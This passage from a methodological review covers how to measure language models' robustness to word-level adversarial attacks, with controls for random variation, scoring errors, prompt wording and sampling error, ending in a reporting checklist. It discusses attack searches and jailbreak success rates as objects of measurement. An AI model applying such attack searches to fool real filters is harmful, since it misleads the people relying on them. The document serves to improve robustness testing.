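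(The paper's abstract gives the range as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the smallest loss.)

Mudryi and Ignatenko selected only altered texts on which the classifiers had failed, so GPT-4o's much smaller losses do not show that it is more robust than the classifiers, or how far a search against GPT-4o itself could lower its accuracy. The selected texts may also be unusual. GPT-4o gave the right star rating to only 29% to 44% of the original reviews, while the classifiers were right on 76% to 78% of the full test set.

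Some of GPT-4o's changed answers may have been correct. When Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed samples of the replacements by hand, they accepted only 38% to 51% of TextFooler's and 36% to 42% of BERT-Attack's. In one headline, Formula 1 "teams" became "commands", because the Ukrainian word for "team" also means "command".

Transferred attacks are still the right test for some purposes. A spammer who cannot send thousands of trial messages to a filter may have to reuse examples made against other models, and the transferred rate estimates that risk. Testing transferred examples also takes little compute and can show that a model has a weakness. To rank models by robustness, however, researchers need a fresh search against each one. Li and colleagues ran every search and then tried every set of examples on every model, which gives both kinds of result separately.

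### Using the strongest attack on each item

Because any one attack may suit one model, a fairer comparison uses several and counts an item as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each face the same 100 reviews, all of which models E and F first labelled correctly:

| Model | Fooled by attack 1 | Fooled by attack 2 | Fooled by both | Fooled by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
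| E | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| F | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The attacks rank the two models differently when used alone, and their average is 25% for both models. Combining the results review by review shows that E is weaker, because the attacks succeed on different reviews for E and mostly on the same ones for F. Chen and colleagues combined attacks in *OASIS* based on a similar observation.

Calculating the combined rate requires results for each item, but papers usually publish only totals. For the AG News tests, the totals for SSPAttack, TextHoaxer and confidence elicitation put Llama's combined rate between 31% and 77% and Mistral's between 38% and 85%. The lower figures assume that the best attack fooled the model on every item the others did, and the higher ones assume that no two attacks fooled it on the same item. These ranges overlap too much to tell which model is weaker. The researchers'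 records for each news item could be used to determine this for these three attacks.

A fair comparison runs the same set of attacks on every model, with the same number of calls for each. The set should include different kinds of search, because three variants of TextFooler might all miss the same weak points, while a top-down attack and one guided by the model's stated confidence are less likely to. Testers can add attacks until a new one hardly changes the combined rate, though an unknown method might still do better.

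Combining attacks also combines their bad examples. If each of four attacks occasionally reverses the meaning of a review, the combined rate will include more of these unfair successes than any single attack's rate would. People should therefore check the altered texts before counting failures. If one attack's text has lost the original meaning, the tester can look at what the other attacks found for that review and count a failure only if at least one altered text still has the original label.

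## Separating the attack from other causes of a changed answer

Suppose a model correctly labels a review positive, an attacker replaces three words, and the model's next answer is scored as wrong. The new words may have caused the change, but the model might also have answered differently if it had seen the original review again, or if someone had replaced three words at random. Or it might have given the right answer in a form that the scoring program could not read. An attack that tries dozens of texts and stops at the first apparent mistake will count all of these cases as successes, so each alternative explanation needs its own control.

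### Random variation

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different labels. Suppose a harmless call changes the label 2% of the time, independently of every other call. One call leaves the label alone with probability 0.98, and 50 calls all do so with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364. The chance of at least one change is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.636.

An attack that makes 50 calls per item would therefore have a measured success rate of about 64% even if its word changes had no effect.

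A real model's answers vary more on some items than on others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that word probabilities vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. This variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a model always gives the same answer on 96% of reviews and chooses between two labels with equal probability on the other 4%. Its average rate of change is still 2%, but 50 calls per review would find a change in only about 4% of reviews. The average rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much of an attack's success is due to chance.

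A resampling baseline measures this directly. The tester sends each unaltered text to the model up to as many times as the attack may query it, stops at the first wrong answer, and reports the share of texts that got one. In a study of jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7b-chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, of which the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies judged replies differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating unaltered requests evidently achieved much of what the jailbreak methods did.

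No such baseline exists for the main word-level results on chat models, but the unguided synonym rewrites of Formento and colleagues are a rough substitute. If each call at a temperature of 0.7 had a 2% chance of randomly changing the answer, 20 tries would have changed about 33% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on film reviews. Only 2.7% changed, so random changes must have been much rarer than that, or confined to a few reviews.

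Randomness can also make an attack less successful. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered SSPAttack's success rate on the same task from 9.7% to 5.4%, possibly because a correct answer given by chance can mislead SSPAttack while it repairs a text.

### Fixed decoding and fresh calls

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation. In each of Formento and colleagues' four main tests, Llama ran at a temperature near zero and labelled between 450 and 452 of 498 film reviews correctly, judging by the published percentages.

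Individual answers can change between runs even when the total is stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task because users cannot set its temperature. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The server processes requests in groups, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same, all 1,000 completions were identical.

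According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature zero is limited to the few items on which the model rates two options nearly equally. This is reassuring for most tests, but a word-level attack tends to produce such items, because it alters a text until the label changes and usually stops just past that point. In one of Formento and colleagues' examples, the altered review begins "the filmmakers obtains as formidable an impact". The score for negative rose from 0.40 to 0.50, which they counted as a success even though 0.50 is a tie.

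The remedy is to send the original and altered texts of each example to the model several more times. The call that found the example is left out because the search selected it for being wrong. Suppose an example counts as real if the altered text gets three or more wrong answers in five new calls. A text with a 2% chance of a wrong answer would pass this test less than once in 10,000 tries, while a borderline text with a 50% chance would pass half the time. Reporting how far the error rate rose, for example from 10% on the original to 70% on the altered text, is therefore more informative than sorting examples into real and false.

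Fresh calls also help when a product runs at a higher temperature. Fixed decoding returns the same answer whether the model gives it a probability of 51% or 99%, so it can exaggerate the effect of a small shift in probability or miss a large one. A tester who wants to know what customers will experience should use the product's own settings and repeat the calls.

A model may word a translation differently on every call without any loss of quality. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that could be used here. It samples many outputs for the original prompt and many for the altered one, converts them into vectors, and tests whether they differ more between the two groups than within each group. A positive result shows that the translations changed, but the tester still has to check whether they got worse.

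### General fragility

A model may also react to almost any change in a text, whichever words the attacker picks. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tests for bias in *Compared to What?*. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence instead, so the first figure may mostly reflect sensitivity to any edit rather than gender bias.

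They also tested two Llama 3.1 models on decisions about patients' care, such as whether someone should visit a clinic. Four kinds of edit, three decisions and two models gave 24 cases. In 14 of these, the edit had a larger effect than resampling the unchanged text, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase. A tester needs both controls, because a comparison with resampling alone would have attributed all 14 effects to the specific edit.

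The paraphrases had to change about as many tokens as the edits did, because larger changes have larger effects. The smaller Llama model reversed 6% of its answers on whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. Comparing an attack that changes a fifth of the words with a control that changes a twentieth would make the attack look more selective than it is.

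The control should also match the attack in the type of change. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the words in ordinary text with WordNet synonyms, GPT-2's average prediction error rose from 3.9 to 5.4. Replacing them with random words instead raised it to 7.4. Compared with random words, a synonym attack could seem harmless even if it had found the most damaging synonyms available, so the control should take its replacements from the attacker's synonym list and pass the same similarity filter.

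The number of tries matters as well. To measure what the guided search adds, the random method needs as many tries as the attack and the same stopping rule. Howe and colleagues built their random baseline this way, although they gave it more rounds than the guided attack because each round was cheaper. Suppose a tester gets these invented results on one set of reviews, all first labelled correctly:

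| Test | Reviews with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Original text, up to 30 calls | 3% |
| One text with random synonyms | 8% |
| Up to 30 texts with random synonyms | 25% |
| Guided attack, up to 30 calls | 40% |

Choosing words by the model's answers raises the guided attack's success rate 15 percentage points above the matched random search's 25%. Up to 3 points of that 25% may be chance, but most of the rest comes from examples on which the model fails after enough random attempts at swapping synonyms, which is also a weakness. A model is fragile in general if its random rate is high and the excess is small. If the reverse is true, it fails mainly on carefully chosen words.

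Yang and colleagues also checked that their comparison could detect a real effect. They changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. A word-level test could include a similar check, for example by reversing the opinion in some reviews and confirming that the predicted label changes far more often than with random synonyms.

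### Answers in the wrong form

An instruction-tuned model can refuse to answer, give two labels or give one that is not on the list. Wang and colleagues count any changed label as a successful attack, so these replies can count as successes too. Their prompt for film reviews lists the five labels but does not tell the model to reply with the label alone. If the model answered "negative" to the original text and "The label is negative" to the altered text, a program that compared the replies literally would record a success. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they handled such replies.

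Scoring errors can also make equally robust models look different. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the scoring program recognises, and m the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = t · α + m · (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on half the items for each of two models, and the scoring program classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A tester should therefore check the scoring program by hand on samples from each model rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

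An attack search makes scoring errors more common because it stops at the first reply that the scoring program marks as wrong. If the program randomly marks 1% of correct replies as wrong, an attack with 50 calls per item would find such an error for about 40% of items.

Translation has the same problem. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations by eight language models into eight languages. Some models refused, offered several translations or added notes, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for only two languages when Briakou and colleagues counted every sentence, but for six when they excluded the sentences that had led any model to reply in this way. They excluded less than 13% of the sentences.

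They found that models refused when the source text seemed harmful or copyrighted, or when it was not ordinary language, and offered alternatives when a short text lacked context. In a word-level attack, a single replacement could cause a refusal by making a sentence sound violent, or lead the model to offer alternatives by removing the word that made its meaning clear.

BLEU penalizes such replies heavily. Suppose a 20-word translation matches its reference exactly, but the model adds a 20-word note that shares nothing with the reference. The shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference fall to 20/40, 19/39, 18/38 and 17/37, and the score falls from 100 to 48. The usual rule attributes this relative drop of 52% to the attack, although the translation is perfect.

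A tester can prevent many of these cases by asking for the answer alone. Briakou and colleagues found that a request to output "the translation and nothing else" worked quite well. The remaining cases need rules that the tester fixes before the attack and applies to the original texts too:

| Reply | Classification | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words around the answer | Extract the label | Remove the notes and score the translation |
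| Several answers | Invalid, unless the task allows several | Score the first one |
| Answer outside the permitted set | Use a fixed list of equivalents, such as "happy" for "joy"; otherwise invalid | Wrong language: invalid |
| Refusal or empty reply | Invalid | Invalid |

The search should continue after an invalid reply, since a later change may produce a wrong answer. The tester can then report two success rates, one for wrong answers only and one that includes invalid replies. If an attack on 400 reviews produces wrong labels for 60 and only invalid replies for another 20, the rates are 15% and 20%. The second rate may matter more to a company whose spam filter lets a message through whenever it cannot parse the model's answer.

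For translation, invalid replies should be counted separately. If they were scored as zero, five refusals in 100 sentences would raise the average relative drop by about five percentage points, even with no bad translations. Leaving them out would hide failures to do the task.

### The wording of the instruction

A text that fools a model under one instruction may not fool it under another. PromptRobust showed that changing the instruction alone can lower accuracy, so a result from a single instruction reflects both the altered text and the particular wording of that instruction.

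Suppose a tester repeats an attack with five reasonable instructions and gets success rates of 18%, 20%, 22%, 24% and 31%. If the tester had used only the last instruction, the model would have looked much weaker than the 23% average suggests. To compare two models, the tester should choose the instructions in advance and compare the models under each one. If a full search for every instruction would take too many calls, the tester can search with one instruction and retest the resulting adversarial examples with the others. This shows whether the weakness depends on the text or on that particular instruction.

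Even when a study tests several wordings of an instruction, it needs to run each one more than once. Romanou and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts but ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation. They therefore treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

### Sampling error

Even with all these controls, a success rate depends on which items happened to be in the test. If an attack succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂ on two models, with n₁ and n₂ attacked items, the standard error of the difference is

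SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two equally robust models. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, and n includes only the items that the model answered correctly before the attack.

Formento and colleagues report that they perturbed 500 texts in each test. Their percentages for confidence elicitation on SST-2 fit 89 successes in 451 attacks on Llama, or 19.7%, and 80 in 446 on Mistral, or 17.9%. The standard error is

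√(0.197 × 0.803/451 + 0.179 × 0.821/446) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The gap of 1.8 points is only 0.7 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 points in Llama's favour to 6.9 in Mistral's, so the test cannot show which model is more robust. For a gap this small to reach two standard errors, each model would need almost 4,000 attacked reviews.

The gaps on the other two datasets are larger but still inconclusive:

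| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89 of 451 | 80 of 446 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| AG News | 95 of 309 | 87 of 227 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| StrategyQA | 137 of 300 | 95 of 242 | 6.4 | 4.3 |

These counts are inferred from the published percentages, which also suggest that the Mistral tests included only 343 news items and 406 StrategyQA questions, not 500. Formento and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their program may have dropped texts for which it could not read Mistral's answers, in which case the two models were tested on different items.

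The evidence that the choice of attack can reverse the ranking of Mistral and Llama is stronger than the evidence for either ranking. On AG News, confidence elicitation's success rate was 7.6 points higher on Mistral than on Llama, while SSPAttack's was 6.7 points higher on Llama. The two gaps differ by 14.3 points, about 2.6 standard errors if all four results are independent.

When both models face the same items, a paired test is more precise because it ignores the items on which they agree. Suppose an attack on 400 shared reviews fools both models on 50, only model A on 40 and only model B on 20. The success rates are 22.5% and 17.5%. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the five-point gap is 1.8 standard errors. If b and c are the numbers of reviews on which only A and only B fail, the paired standard error is

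√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 + 20 − 20²/400) / 400 = 0.019.

The same gap is now 2.6 standard errors. A paired bootstrap, which Yang and colleagues used for rates like these, gives a similar result. It draws items at random many times and recalculates both rates on each draw. It also works for average losses in translation quality.

A gap that could be due to chance does not show that two models are equally robust. To support that claim, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *M-GATE* used a margin of 5% of the scale to check whether temperature zero gave results close to those at the default temperature. With that margin, the SST-2 results could not show that Llama and Mistral are equivalent either.

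These formulas don't account for chance variation that affects every item at once. Wang and colleagues' attack trains one surrogate model for the whole test, so an unlucky surrogate could lower the success rate on all the texts. When they changed how the attack converts texts into vectors, success rates ranged from about 40% to 50%, but no method was consistently best, and they attributed the differences to chance. Attacks that train a surrogate need several complete runs, each with a newly trained surrogate.

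### A reporting checklist

A comparison of word-level robustness should report:

1. the exact model versions, instructions, temperature and scoring rules;
2. the number of items tested, answered correctly at first, shared by all models and dropped, with the reasons for dropping them;
3. the permitted changes and the call budget, which should be the same for every model;
4. how often the unaltered text gets a wrong answer within that budget;
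5. how often random replacements succeed with the same word list, number of changes, filters and tries;
6. how often the found examples fail again on fresh calls and under other instructions;
7. wrong answers and invalid replies as separate figures;
8. the share of altered texts whose correct answer people judged to be unchanged;
9. the difference between models with its confidence interval, from a paired test where the items are shared.
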